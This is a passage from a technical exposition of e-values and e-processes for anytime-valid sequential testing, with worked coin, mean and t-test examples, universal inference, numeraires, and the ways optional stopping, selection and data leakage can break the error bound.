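The previous section showed that a score based on the latest toss alone is an e-value at every toss but is not safe to stop at will. With a composite null hypothesis, even a running product can have this problem. An example is the null hypothesis that the tosses are independent and all have the same, unspecified probability of heads. Under the alternative, the first toss is fair and each later toss differs from the one before with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio of this alternative to a fair coin is 1 after the first toss. Each later toss multiplies it by 1.6 if the outcome changes and by 0.4 if it repeats.

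After any fixed number of tosses, this ratio is an e-value for every coin. For example, a coin with heads probability θ gives two different outcomes in two tosses with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is at most 1/2. The expected ratio is therefore at most 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. Now suppose that heads has probability 0.75, and that the researcher stops after the first toss if it lands heads and after the second otherwise. The expected ratio is

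0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 1.075,

so the ratio is not an e-process. After a tail, this coin is likely to land heads next, and the factor for the second toss then has an expected value of 1.3.

The condition for a safe product carries over from the simple case, except that each factor B_t must now be an e-value given the past under every P in the null hypothesis. If M_t is the product, then

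E_P[M_t | F_{t−1}] = M_{t−1} × E_P[B_t | F_{t−1}] ≤ M_{t−1},

which makes M a test supermartingale under every P at once, and so an e-process. The poorest account is then no lower than M, because the same bet can go into all of them.

### Betting on a bounded mean

Suppose that a school marks tests on a scale from 0 to 1, and the null hypothesis is that the next mark always has expected value μ, whatever the marks so far. This set contains every distribution on the scale with mean μ, including one where all marks equal μ and one where all marks are 0 or 1. The distributions have no common density, so the bettor cannot simply write down a likelihood ratio. But they can bet on the mark itself. Before each mark X_i, they choose a number λ_i, and the wealth after t marks is

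K_t = (1 + λ_1(X_1 − μ)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − μ)).

Each factor has expected value 1 given the past, because X_i − μ has expected value 0 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The bettor must also keep every factor nonnegative. A mark of 0 gives a factor of 1 − λμ, so λ can be at most 1/μ. A mark of 1 gives a factor of 1 + λ(1 − μ), so λ must be at least −1/(1 − μ). If the null hypothesis is that the mean is at most μ, the bettor may only bet on high marks, so λ must lie between 0 and 1/μ. K is then a test supermartingale.

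For positive λ, the bettor stakes a share λμ of their wealth on a ticket that costs 1 and pays X/μ. A coin is the special case in which every mark is 0 or 1. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, as in the bet on 0.6.

The choice of λ determines how fast the wealth grows. If the null hypothesis is that the mean is at most 0.4, but the marks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best constant λ is about 1.23, which stakes roughly half of the wealth each time. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of 0.061 per mark, so the wealth takes about 49 marks to reach 20. Staking everything, with λ = 2.5, gives a growth rate of −0.08, because marks near 0 wipe out almost all of the wealth.

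A bettor who does not know the distribution can use a plug-in method, which chooses the λ that would have earned the highest growth rate on the marks so far. Ramdas and Wang suggest staking at most half of the wealth by default. They also show that without a cap, the growth rate approaches that of the best constant stake if the observations are independent and come from one distribution. Hendriks suggested betting on a bounded mean in 2018. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proposed it independently and developed the betting strategies. In their survey, Ramdas and colleagues call betting the most powerful way to estimate a bounded mean with a confidence sequence.

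### The t-test and its unknown scale

Researchers use the t-test to ask whether the mean of normally distributed measurements is zero when they do not know the standard deviation σ. The null hypothesis contains one distribution for every positive σ. A natural alternative fixes the effect size δ, the mean divided by the standard deviation, so that the mean is δσ. The score is the Bayes factor

E_t = ∫ p(x_1, …, x_t | mean δσ, scale σ) dσ/σ ÷ ∫ p(x_1, …, x_t | mean 0, scale σ) dσ/σ,

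where both integrals run over all positive σ.

Averaging over the null hypothesis does not generally give an e-value, but it does here because the weight is 1/σ. The range from 1 to 2 has the same weight as the range from 10 to 20, so switching from metres to centimetres does not change the weighting. The total weight is infinite, so 1/σ is not a probability distribution, but the ratio is still well defined and depends only on the proportions x_i/|x_1|. When the mean is zero, these proportions have the same distribution for every σ, so the null hypothesis is simple if only the proportions are recorded. E_t is the likelihood ratio for the sequence of proportions, and is therefore a test martingale with respect to that sequence. The guarantee covers only stopping rules that depend on the proportions alone, a restriction discussed in the next section.

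With δ = 0.5, the score after one measurement is 1.38 if the measurement is positive and 0.62 if it is negative. Its size doesn't matter, because a measurement of 3 could be large or small relative to σ. After two measurements, the score is 2.13 if both are 1 or both are 3. It is only 1.66 if they are 1 and 10, because those values suggest a large spread around zero.

Ramdas and colleagues trace this likelihood ratio to Rushton in 1950, and its use with arbitrary stopping to Lai in 1976. They also report that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues more recently showed that, at every stopping time based on the proportions, no other e-value has a higher worst-case expected logarithm over all σ in the alternative. A researcher who does not want to fix δ can average the likelihood ratio over many effect sizes, weighted by a prior on δ. A heavy-tailed prior gives the Bayesian t-test that Harold Jeffreys introduced.

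### Universal inference

When no single bet works against the whole null hypothesis, universal inference provides an e-process, provided that the distributions have likelihoods. The formula is

U_t = q(x_1, …, x_t) / max_P p(x_1, …, x_t),

where the maximum runs over all P in the null hypothesis. The numerator comes from a mixture of alternatives, or from an estimate that uses only earlier observations, as with a simple null hypothesis. To see why U is an e-process, take any P in the null hypothesis. The maximum is at least p(x_1, …, x_t), so U_t is at most q/p, which is a test martingale for P. U_t is therefore the wealth of the poorest of the parallel accounts, all of which use the same alternative q.

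A test of two coin tosses shows why the denominator has to be a maximum. The null hypothesis is that the tosses come from a coin with some unknown heads probability θ, and the alternative is that they alternate, starting with tails. If the tosses land tails and then heads, the numerator is 1. A coin with heads probability θ gives this result with probability θ(1 − θ), which averages 1/6 under a uniform prior on θ, so the Bayes factor is 6. But a fair coin gives this result a quarter of the time, so the Bayes factor has an expected value of 6/4 = 1.5 if the coin is fair, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value. It is an e-value only if someone actually picks the coin at random from the prior. Universal inference divides by the maximum of θ(1 − θ), which is 1/4, and so gives 4. Its expected value is 4θ(1 − θ), which is at most 1 for every coin.

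*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to sequences in which each toss may depend on the one before. Let a be the probability of heads after tails, and b the probability of heads after heads. Under the null hypothesis, a = b. The bettor does not know a or b, so they spread their money evenly over all values of a and b from 0 to 1, and treat the first toss as fair.

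Suppose that 20 tosses strictly alternate, starting with tails. There are ten changes from tails to heads, with probability a each, and nine changes from heads to tails, with probability 1 − b each. The numerator is

1/2 × ∫ a^10 da × ∫ (1 − b)^9 db = 1/2 × 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/220.

A fair coin fits ten heads and ten tails best, and it gives this sequence a probability of 1/2^20, or 1/1,048,576. The e-value is therefore 1,048,576/220, or about 4,770. It passed 20 at the eleventh toss. A bettor who had known the pattern and staked everything on it would have 1,048,576 units, so not knowing a and b makes the e-value 220 times smaller. But that bettor would have lost everything at the first toss that broke the pattern.

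The choice of alternatives determines which patterns the score can detect. The bettor could also use alternatives in which the first two tosses are fair and each later toss depends on the previous two, with a uniform prior on each of the four probabilities.

| Result of 20 tosses | E-value, dependence on the last toss | E-value, dependence on the last two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 4,770 | 2,620 |
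| Ten heads, then ten tails | 477 | 162 |
| Two tails, two heads, and so on | 0.15 | 291 |

The sequence in the last row is perfectly regular, but after any toss the next one is a repeat about half the time, so a bettor who looks only at the last toss sees nothing unusual. Ramdas and colleagues use this pattern as a counterexample and show that the score then tends to zero. To fix this, they split the money over all memory lengths k, giving each a share of 6/(π²k²), so that the shares add up to 1. About 15% of the money goes to k = 2, so the total in the last row would be at least 44.

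Universal inference also covers some problems with few or no other valid tests. Two examples are testing whether data come from a mixture of normal distributions and testing whether they come from a log-concave density, which is a density whose logarithm is concave, such as the normal, exponential or uniform. Ramdas and Wang know of no other valid test for either. If the maximum in the denominator is too hard to compute, the test stays valid with any upper bound in its place, because a larger denominator only lowers the score.

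### Why exchangeability needs an e-process

A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Independent tosses of one coin are exchangeable, and so are repeated tosses of a single coin picked at random from a bag. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails is a mixture of coins in this sense. If a score's expected value is at most 1 for each coin, it is also at most 1 for any mixture of coins, so the e-process above tests exchangeability as well.

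No test supermartingale can do this usefully for someone who sees every toss. Suppose that M is a test supermartingale for every coin, and let m be its value after some sequence of tosses. Let m_H and m_T be its values if the next toss lands heads or tails. Then for every θ strictly between 0 and 1,

θ × m_H + (1 − θ) × m_T ≤ m.

As θ approaches 1, this gives m_H ≤ m, and as θ approaches 0, it gives m_T ≤ m. M therefore never rises, so it can never provide evidence against the null hypothesis.

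Ramdas and colleagues prove this with a more general argument. If a process is a test supermartingale for each of several distributions, it remains one when the data switch from one of these distributions to another partway through. Switching coins between tosses can produce any distribution over sequences of heads and tails, including those the researcher wants to detect. The process is therefore also a supermartingale under these alternatives.

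An e-process has to be safe only when judged from the start, and only against a single coin that produces the whole sequence. After 20 alternating tosses, the null hypothesis still includes a coin with heads probability 0.9, which would make heads likely on the next toss. But the account that bets against this coin already holds about 130 million units, because such a coin would almost never alternate for so long. The account against the fair coin holds the least, so it determines the score.

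In the two-toss example, the e-process can rise on average from one toss to the next, which a supermartingale cannot do. After a first tail, the score is 1, because a coin that always lands tails fits perfectly. If the coin is fair, the next toss takes the score to 4 or 0, which averages 2. The score still meets the definition of an e-process because a first head would have reduced it to 0. Before the first toss, the expected score is therefore 1/2 after one toss and 1 after two.

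Ramdas and colleagues report the same gap for log-concave densities, where no useful test supermartingale exists but universal inference works. For exchangeability, Vovk found that useful test martingales do exist in a coarser filtration, but they were less powerful than the e-process in experiments on binary sequences.

Some deviations cannot be detected by any method. If the first toss comes from one coin and all later tosses come from another with a different bias, the sequence is not exchangeable, but a single toss is too little evidence to show it. Someone who sees only one sequence also cannot tell whether the coin was drawn at random from a bag of coins with different biases or had a bias that was fixed all along.

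### The log-optimal e-value

Universal inference is easy to set up, but its e-values are smaller than they need to be. Under the earlier alternative, each toss differs from the last with probability 0.8. If the researcher plans to toss exactly twice, this alternative gives heads-tails and tails-heads a probability of 0.4 each, and heads-heads and tails-tails a probability of 0.1 each. When the two tosses match, the best-fitting coin always lands on that side, so the maximum likelihood is 1.

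| Result of two tosses | Universal inference | Likelihood ratio to a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome changes | 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 | 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 |
| Outcome repeats | 0.1/1 = 0.1 | 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 |

The likelihood ratio to a fair coin and the universal inference statistic are both e-values for every coin, but the likelihood ratio is never lower and is sometimes four times as high. When the alternative is true, the expected logarithm is 0.19 for the likelihood ratio and −0.08 for universal inference.

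This likelihood ratio is the numeraire, the e-value with the highest expected logarithm under a simple alternative Q. The numeraire E* is defined as an e-value that is positive with probability 1 under Q and satisfies E_Q[E/E*] ≤ 1 for every e-value E. In finance, a numeraire is the asset in whose units one measures all others. Here, the inequality means that if Q is true, no other e-value gains on average when measured in units of E*. Since ln y ≤ y − 1, it also implies that no other e-value has a higher expected logarithm under Q. Ramdas and Wang state that a numeraire exists for every null hypothesis and every simple alternative, and that any two numeraires agree with probability 1 under Q.

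When densities exist, the numeraire has the form q/p*, where p* is called the reverse information projection of Q. If the null hypothesis is a finite set, p* is the mixture of its members that is closest to Q in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For larger sets, p* may be a limit of such mixtures, or a more general measure whose total is below 1. The numeraire dominates universal inference because an average of likelihoods cannot exceed the largest of them, so q/p* is at least q/max p on all data. This remains true in the general case. If the alternative is composite, the researcher can first mix it into one distribution and then find the numeraire for the mixture.

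Several bets described so far are numeraires. The bet on 0.6 against a fair coin is the numeraire for the null hypothesis that heads has probability at most 1/2. For a single mark and a uniform alternative, the factor with λ = 1.23 is the numeraire for the null hypothesis that the mean is at most 0.4.

However, a numeraire is defined for a fixed amount of data, and a sequence of numeraires for growing samples is not in general an e-process. In the alternating example, the likelihood ratio to a fair coin is the numeraire at each sample size, but stopping after a first head raised its expected value to 1.075.

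One remedy is to calculate the numeraire separately for each batch of tosses, such as each new pair, and multiply the results. With pairs, the product is a test supermartingale for someone who looks only after complete pairs. Twenty alternating tosses give 1.6^10, or about 110. The bettor ignores any change between the end of one pair and the start of the next.

Ramdas and Wang describe another remedy that allows stopping after any observation. Choose weights w(1), w(2), … that add up to 1, and let E^(j) be the numeraire for the first j observations. The score after n observations is

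M_n = w(1)E^(1) + … + w(n)E^(n).

At any stopping time, this is at most the full weighted sum over all j, whose expected value is at most 1. With weights proportional to 1/(n (ln n)²) from n = 2 on, the loss relative to the latest numeraire is at most a factor of about 100,000 at 1,000 observations. This factor is large, but it matters little in the long run if the wealth grows exponentially. Universal inference needs no such correction and is also easier to compute in many problems.

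### Why every efficient method rests on martingales

All of these constructions rely on martingales, either directly or through the parallel accounts. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) proves that every admissible e-process, sequential test, confidence sequence and anytime-valid p-value must use nonnegative martingales, explicitly or implicitly. For p-values, a variant called a max-martingale can take their place. An e-process is admissible if no other e-process is always at least as high and sometimes higher, and the paper defines admissibility similarly for the other three.

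With a simple null hypothesis, the theorem means that an admissible e-process is itself a test martingale. With a composite one, it must equal the wealth of the poorest account,

S_t = inf_P M_t^P,

where each M^P is a test martingale for its own P. The theorem does not require one martingale that works for the whole null hypothesis, which would contradict the results on exchangeability. The formula also requires the null hypothesis to be locally dominated. This means that there is one reference distribution such that any event in a finite stretch of data that is impossible under the reference is impossible under every member of the null hypothesis. The set of all coins meets this condition, with a fair coin as the reference. The set of all distributions of marks with mean μ does not, because it includes distributions concentrated on any of uncountably many values.

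The formula is a necessary condition for admissibility. The minimum over badly chosen accounts is still a valid e-process, but it may not be admissible. Ramdas and colleagues give separate sufficient conditions.

Their main example shows how looking for waste can improve a test. The null hypothesis is that each observation x is symmetric around zero, given the past. An older method multiplies the bettor's wealth by g(x) = exp(λx − λ²x²/2) for each observation. With λ = 1, an observation of 1 gives a factor of 1.65 and an observation of −1 gives 0.22. These observations are equally likely under the null hypothesis, and their factors average only 0.94, so the bettor is wasting money. The improved bet keeps g(x) for positive x and uses 2 − g(−x) for negative x. An observation of −1 then gives 0.35, the average is exactly 1, and the bettor's wealth is never lower than under the older method.

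## When the error bound holds and when it fails

### What the user may do

The error bound holds even if a researcher checks the e-process's score after every observation and stops for any reason based on the recorded information, such as a high score or one so low that continuing seems pointless. It also holds if the researcher stops for a reason unrelated to the data, such as a funding cut, or continues past the planned end.

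Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss finds this promising and pays for 30 more patients. No standard p-value fits this situation. A 5% test on the first 50 patients may already have an error rate of 5%, so any second chance to reject raises the rate above 5%. If a different result would have led to an extension, the problem remains even when the boss hears the exact p-value and withdraws the offer, because an error rate depends on what would have happened with other data.

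With e-values, the researchers can multiply the score from the first 50 patients by the score from the next 30, or by 1 if there is no second batch. The product is valid because, whatever the first batch showed, the second factor has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Grünwald and colleagues call this optional continuation. The first result may also influence the second study's size and which patients it enrols. If the two studies test different null hypotheses, the product is evidence against the claim that both are true, but it doesn't show which one is false.

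The decision to include a study must come before its result. Suppose ten finished trials each give an e-value of 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability under the null hypothesis, and a reviewer multiplies only the favourable ones. Each trial then contributes a factor of 1.5 or 1, which averages 1.25, and the product of ten averages 1.25^10 ≈ 9.3.

### Times chosen with hindsight

If a score climbs to 400 and falls back to 30 before the researcher stops, the e-value is 30. "Stop at the peak" is not a stopping time, because the researcher cannot tell at the time whether the score will rise further.

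The highest wealth reached can overstate the evidence without limit. The expected value of a nonnegative quantity is the integral, over all positive x, of the probability that it reaches x. For a fair coin and the bet on 0.6, the wealth reaches any x above 1 with probability at least 1/(1.2x), by the same argument that put the false rejection rate between 4.2% and 5%. The integral of 1/(1.2x) from 1 upwards is infinite, so the expected highest wealth is infinite too. The average grows gradually with the number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the highest wealth averages about 20, almost all of it from extremely rare lucky runs, while the wealth itself still averages 1. Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show that the expected highest value is also infinite for many test martingales used in practice, unless the bettor soon stops betting or shrinks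 the bets very quickly.

A researcher can keep a rejection even if the score later falls, because Ville's inequality guarantees that, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of the score ever reaching 1/alpha is at most alpha. With alpha fixed at 0.05, the researcher may reject once the score reaches 20 and keep that rejection if the score later falls to 3, but the e-value to report at that later time is 3.

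Someone who wants to report the peak as an e-value has to shrink it with an adjuster. Ville's inequality also shows how much shrinking is enough. Under the null hypothesis, the peak reaches x with probability at most 1/x. The worst case is therefore a random variable Y that reaches x with probability exactly 1/x for every x from 1 up, which has density 1/x². If A is an increasing function, the adjusted peak has an expected value no higher than that of A(Y), so it is an e-value if

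∫ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1,

where the integral runs from 1 to infinity. For A(x) = √x − 1, the integral is 2 − 1 = 1, so this function just qualifies. A peak of 400 becomes √400 − 1 = 19.

| Highest value reached | √x − 1 | (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)² | 2x/(ln x)², or 0 below e² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 19 | 10.9 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 118 | 236 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 5,239 | 10,478 |

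All three functions use the full allowance of 1. The function in the last column gives the highest scores at these values, but it turns every peak below e² ≈ 7.4 into zero. The researcher must choose the function before seeing the peak. The adjusted score is smaller than the peak, but it never falls, which is useful when an effect appears for a while and then disappears.

### Information outside the filtration

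An e-process's error guarantee covers only stopping times of its own filtration, so the decision to stop must depend only on the information in that filtration. The guarantee can fail if the e-process uses a coarser record than the researcher sees and the researcher uses the extra detail to decide when to stop. Such coarser records are used in some tests of whether the digits in a sequence of zeros and ones are independent and have the same distribution.

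A conformal test martingale gives each new digit a rank between 0 and 1. A one gets a random number between 0 and the share of ones so far, counting the new digit, and a zero gets a random number between that share and 1. If the sequence is random, the ranks are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bettor can then bet on high ranks by multiplying the wealth by 1 + (rank − 1/2) each time, which is a fair bet for someone who sees only the ranks.

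Choe and Ramdas generated random sequences in which each digit was a one with probability 0.3, and stopped at the first five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the wealth when they stopped averaged 1.39, which is above the limit of 1 on an e-value's expected value. The universal inference score, which is valid for someone who sees every digit, averaged 0.25, also at stopping.

A sequence that opens with five zeros shows where the excess comes from. The next digit's rank averages 1/12 if the digit is a one and 1/2 if it is a zero. The expected rank is 0.3 × 1/12 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.375, so the next bet multiplies the wealth by 0.875 on average. Someone who sees the digits stops before this bet because it loses on average, but someone who sees only the ranks cannot tell when it is coming.

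The t-test has the same weakness because its score uses only the ratios between the measurements. Choe and Ramdas describe a calculation by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in which the measurements are standard normal, so the null hypothesis is true. The researcher takes a second measurement only if the absolute value of the first is between about 0.44 and 1.70. With a suitable bet, the score then averages 1.19. *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (2026) studies a related case, normal observations with an unknown mean, in which the coarser record lacks only the first observation.

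Information can also leak between streams. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example with two streams of fair coin tosses, in which the second stream always shows the first stream's next toss. A bettor on the first stream starts with wealth 1, which grows by half on each head and falls by half on each tail. After one toss, the bettor looks at the second stream and plays once more only if the next toss is a head. The four equally likely final values of the wealth are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

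The bound on false rejections still holds in all these cases, because the probability that a score ever reaches 20 does not depend on who is watching or when they stop. If the bettor in the last example always leaves just before the first tail, the forbidden rule introduced earlier, their final wealth averages 2. But it reaches 20 only after at least eight heads in a row, which has probability 1/256. Anytime-valid p-values and confidence sequences also remain valid, since they rest on probabilities rather than expected values. These guarantees hold only if the extra information affects when the bettor stops and not how they bet. A bettor who could see a toss in the second stream before choosing how much to stake on it would win every time.

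The e-BH method uses e-values to test many hypotheses at once while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. Wang and colleagues warn that if researchers stop all the data streams at a moment chosen by looking across them, the limit can grow by a factor of as much as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/G for G hypotheses. With 20 hypotheses, this factor is 3.6, so a limit of 5% becomes 18%. The limit does not grow if the streams are independent, or if each stream's bets remain fair given everything recorded so far in all of them.

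Applying an adjuster to the peak of an e-process gives an e-value at any stopping time, whatever else the researcher knows. This is because the derivation above used only the probability that the peak reaches x, which is the same for every observer. In the experiment with five zeros, the adjusted score averaged 0.60. Choe and Ramdas also prove a partial converse, that if an increasing function of the peak gives such an e-value for every e-process, it must satisfy the adjuster condition.

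They call the loss from adjustment logarithmic because the better adjusters divide a large peak x by roughly (ln x)². If the score grows exponentially, this division does not change its long-run growth rate, whereas taking the square root halves it. In one of their simulations, the probability of a one switched between 0.3 and 0.5 every 100 digits. They averaged the universal inference score with the adjusted conformal score and tested at the 10% level over 2,000 digits. This test rejected in 65% of runs. Without the adjustment, it rejected in 84%, but the unadjusted average is not an e-process. When the probability switched by a larger amount, both versions rejected in every run.

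Combining the two scores is useful because universal inference detects dependence between neighbouring digits, while the conformal score detects a change in their frequency. Choe and Ramdas applied both scores to days of high volatility in the S&P 500 share index from 2019 to 2023. The universal inference score rose around March 2020, the conformal score rose in 2022, and their adjusted average rose in both periods.

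### Choosing the best of several scores

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a wheel with 20 slots is fair, and 20 bettors each stake one unit on a different slot. Each bet pays 20 units with probability 1/20 under the null, so its payoff is an e-value. One bettor wins on every spin, so someone who reports only the winner's payoff will always have an "e-value" of 20 and will always reject a fair wheel.

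However a researcher selects one of 20 e-values, its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 20, because it can't exceed the sum of all 20. If the e-values are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches 20 under the null hypothesis can still be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Researchers make this kind of selection when they try several bets, priors or adjusters and report the one that worked. Restarting from 1 unit after a bad start and ignoring the first attempt has the same effect.

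An average of the scores with weights fixed in advance remains valid no matter how the scores depend on each other. Averaging amounts to splitting one unit of money among the bets, as in the method of mixtures. On the wheel, the average of the 20 scores is always 1. Such an average of e-processes is also valid at every stopping time if they share a filtration. If they don't, the researcher first has to adjust the e-processes that have a coarser filtration.

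The average of several scores is smaller than the best score by at most a constant factor. If the best of 20 scores reaches 400, their equally weighted average is at least 20. A researcher who expects one of the bets to do well can put half the money on it in advance, and the weighted average is then at least half of that bet's score.

Searching over hypotheses creates the same problem. Physicists call it the look-elsewhere effect: an excess somewhere in the data is less surprising when there were many places for it to appear. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, give the example of the CDF experiment at the Tevatron collider, which scanned 5,036 mass distributions in 399 classes of collisions. If each distribution had its own e-process, each would need a threshold of 20 × 5,036 = 100,720 to keep the probability of any false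 alarm below 5%. The average of the e-processes needs to reach only 20, but it tests whether the standard theory fits all the distributions, and a high average does not identify which ones the theory fails to fit.

The number of places searched is partly a matter of judgement. Grosso and colleagues point out that an excess may look notable to a student who scans one distribution but unremarkable to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds of searches. They therefore ask analysts to state which range they searched. They also describe a "look-elsewhen" effect, which arises because an excess can appear at different times as data accumulate. An e-process accounts for this effect but not for the number of places searched.

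### A null hypothesis that leaves out the truth

The error bound holds only for the distributions in the null hypothesis. A test of whether a coin is fair may therefore reject far too often if the coin is fair but another of the test's assumptions is false.

For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that the tosses are fair and independent, and a software error records every toss twice. The bet on 0.6 now multiplies the wealth by 1.44 after each head and by 0.64 after each tail, so the wealth is the square of what it should be. It reaches the rejection threshold of 20 when the correct wealth reaches √20 ≈ 4.5. A fair coin does this with probability between 19% and 22%, about four times the nominal 5%. The rejection is technically correct, because the recorded tosses are not independent, but it would be wrong to conclude that the coin is biased. Less obvious versions of this mistake include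 counting several measurements of one patient as separate patients and treating pupils from the same class as independent.

A wider null hypothesis can help keep the error bound valid. For instance, a researcher who is unsure about the variance of normal data can use the t-test score instead of a likelihood ratio that assumes a known variance. The score then usually grows more slowly, because the bound has to hold under more distributions.

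### Bets that use their own outcome

Each bet must depend only on information from before its outcome, and a small programming error can break this condition. The smoothed plug-in bettor described earlier estimates the heads probability before each toss as (k + 1)/(t + 2), where k is the number of heads in the t tosses so far. If the program updates k and t one line too early, they include the toss it is about to bet on. The bettor then gains on the first toss however it lands. If it lands heads, the estimate is 2/3 and the factor is (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3. If it lands tails, the estimated probability of tails is 2/3 and the factor is again 4/3.

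Given the first t tosses of a fair coin, the expected value of the next factor in the faulty score is (t + 4)/(t + 3). Multiplying these expected values gives an expected score of (n + 3)/3 after n tosses, or about 34 after 100. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, the correct score is 0.12 and the faulty one is 6.3. After about 1,020 tosses, the faulty score exceeds 20 for every possible sequence, so the program rejects every coin, even a fair one.

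Other forms of this mistake are harder to spot. An analyst may standardise all measurements by the mean and spread of the complete data set before computing the score, or tune the stakes on the same data used to compute the score. Ramdas and colleagues mention default Bayesian priors that depend on the sample size. When the sample size depends on the data, such a prior makes the first bets depend on how long the experiment will last.

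### Dropped data

The error bound still holds when an experiment leaves out observations, as long as it decides to leave each one out before seeing the outcome. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) proves this for experiments that keep a separate score for each subgroup. A subgroup's score changes only when the experiment observes a member of that subgroup, and it remains a test supermartingale if the choice of whom to observe uses only earlier information.

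Leaving out observations after seeing them can make false rejection certain. Suppose an analyst discards one tail in five as a faulty toss. With a fair coin, heads then make up 5/9 of the recorded tosses. The logarithm of the wealth from the bet on 0.6 grows by 0.002 per recorded toss on average, so the wealth is certain to reach 20 eventually. In about half of runs, it does so within roughly 400 recorded tosses. If the analyst discards one tail in ten, the wealth still shrinks in the long run, but the 5% bound no longer applies. Patients who leave a trial because the treatment is not working can have the same effect as discarding tails.

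A limit on what an instrument can record need not cause problems for a likelihood ratio. In Pratt's voltmeter example, retold by Chugg and colleagues, a statistician analyses the voltages of some electron tubes, all below 10, and then learns that the meter stops at 10. The p-value changes because it depends on results that might have occurred, including readings above 10. The likelihood ratio stays the same because the limit does not affect the probabilities of the actual readings. If a reading had hit the limit, the correct factor for it would have been the ratio of the probabilities of a voltage of 10 or more under the two hypotheses.

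### Bounds that hold only for large samples

Some methods replace an unknown quantity with an estimate, or the true distribution with a normal one. Their error bound is approximate and becomes more accurate as the sample grows. A researcher who checks the result after every observation also checks it when the sample is still tiny and the approximation may be poor.

A score for testing whether a mean is 1/2 may divide by the estimated standard deviation. After three heads in a row, this estimate is zero and the score is infinite. A fair coin starts with three equal tosses one time in four. A common precaution is to begin monitoring only after a minimum number of observations. The approximation then has to be good at all later looks jointly. An error bound that converges to 5% at a single fixed sample size, as that size grows, does not ensure this. The ordinary p-value with normal approximation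 has that property, but with continued monitoring it is certain to fall below 0.05 eventually, even when the null hypothesis is true.

### A checklist for a reported e-process

To claim the error bound, an analyst first needs a precise null hypothesis and an argument that the score's expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution in that hypothesis. Calling the score an e-value does not establish this. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a code length from data compression can look like an e-value without being one. This happens, for instance, if an analyst tries four compression programs and uses the shortest result. A decoder would need 2 more bits to know which program to run, so the analyst has to divide the score by 4.

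The table lists further conditions. The last two columns give the consequences when a condition fails, with alpha fixed in advance.

| Condition | Is the reported number still an e-value? | Does the bound on false rejections hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives the score at the time of stopping, not its peak | No, unless the researcher adjusts the peak | Yes |
| The decision to stop used only information in the score's filtration | Not in general; adjusting the peak repairs it | Yes |
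| The researcher used one score, or weights fixed in advance | No, unless the researcher divides the best score by the number tried | Only after the same division |
| The report states every hypothesis the researcher searched | Not for a hypothesis picked because of its score | Only after dividing by the number searched |
| Each bet used only information from before its outcome | No | No |
| Researchers decided which observations and studies to include before seeing their results | No | No |
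| The way the data arose fits the other assumptions in the null hypothesis, such as independence | Not in general | Not in general |
| The bound is exact at every sample size | Only approximately, and perhaps not at early looks | Only approximately, and perhaps not at early looks |

A reader can use the published data and code to check some of these conditions, such as whether a bet depends on the outcome it is placed on. The reader cannot tell from the final data set whether the researchers discarded observations or left scores unreported. Checking for that requires a complete log of the experiment or a plan that the researchers registered before the first observation.

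## What the freedom to stop costs in sample size and power

The bound on type I error does not guarantee any power, which is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a given alternative is true. For example, the constant process equal to 1 is an e-process for every null hypothesis, but it never reaches the rejection threshold of 20, so a test based on it has a type I error rate of zero and no power. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a type II error, and its probability is 1 minus the power.

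### Four ways to test the same coin

A test that may run forever can still reject later, however long it has gone without rejecting. Statisticians call such a test a power-one test if it is certain to reject eventually when the alternative is true, while its probability of ever rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most alpha. The bet on a heads probability of 0.6 is a power-one test if 0.6 is the true probability, because the logarithm of the wealth then grows on average. Its type II error is zero only if sampling can continue without limit, so anyone with limited time or data needs to know how long the test takes to reject.

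Suppose the null hypothesis is a fair coin, the alternative is a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads, and alpha is 0.05. A one-sided test with a fixed sample needs about 153 tosses for 80% power by the usual normal approximation, or 158 by exact calculation, with rejection at 90 heads or more. If the alternative is true, the bet on 0.6 reaches the rejection threshold of 20 after about 153 tosses on average, slightly more than the rough figure of 149 given earlier. That average is close to the fixed sample size, but the betting test's stopping times vary widely. Half of the runs reject within about 117 tosses, 80% within 220 and 95% within 390, while about 1% continue past 600.

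The table compares four designs. The figures for the three sequential designs are approximations that treat log wealth as Brownian motion, with a correction for the final jump past the boundary.

| Design | Power if heads has probability 0.6 | Average tosses if 0.6 | Average tosses if fair | Most tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 80% | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| Bet on 0.6, no limit | 100% | 153 | at least 95% of runs never end | no limit |
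| Bet on 0.6, limit of 220 tosses | 80% | 128 | 216 | 220 |
| Wald's test with two boundaries | 82% | 101 | 71 | no limit |

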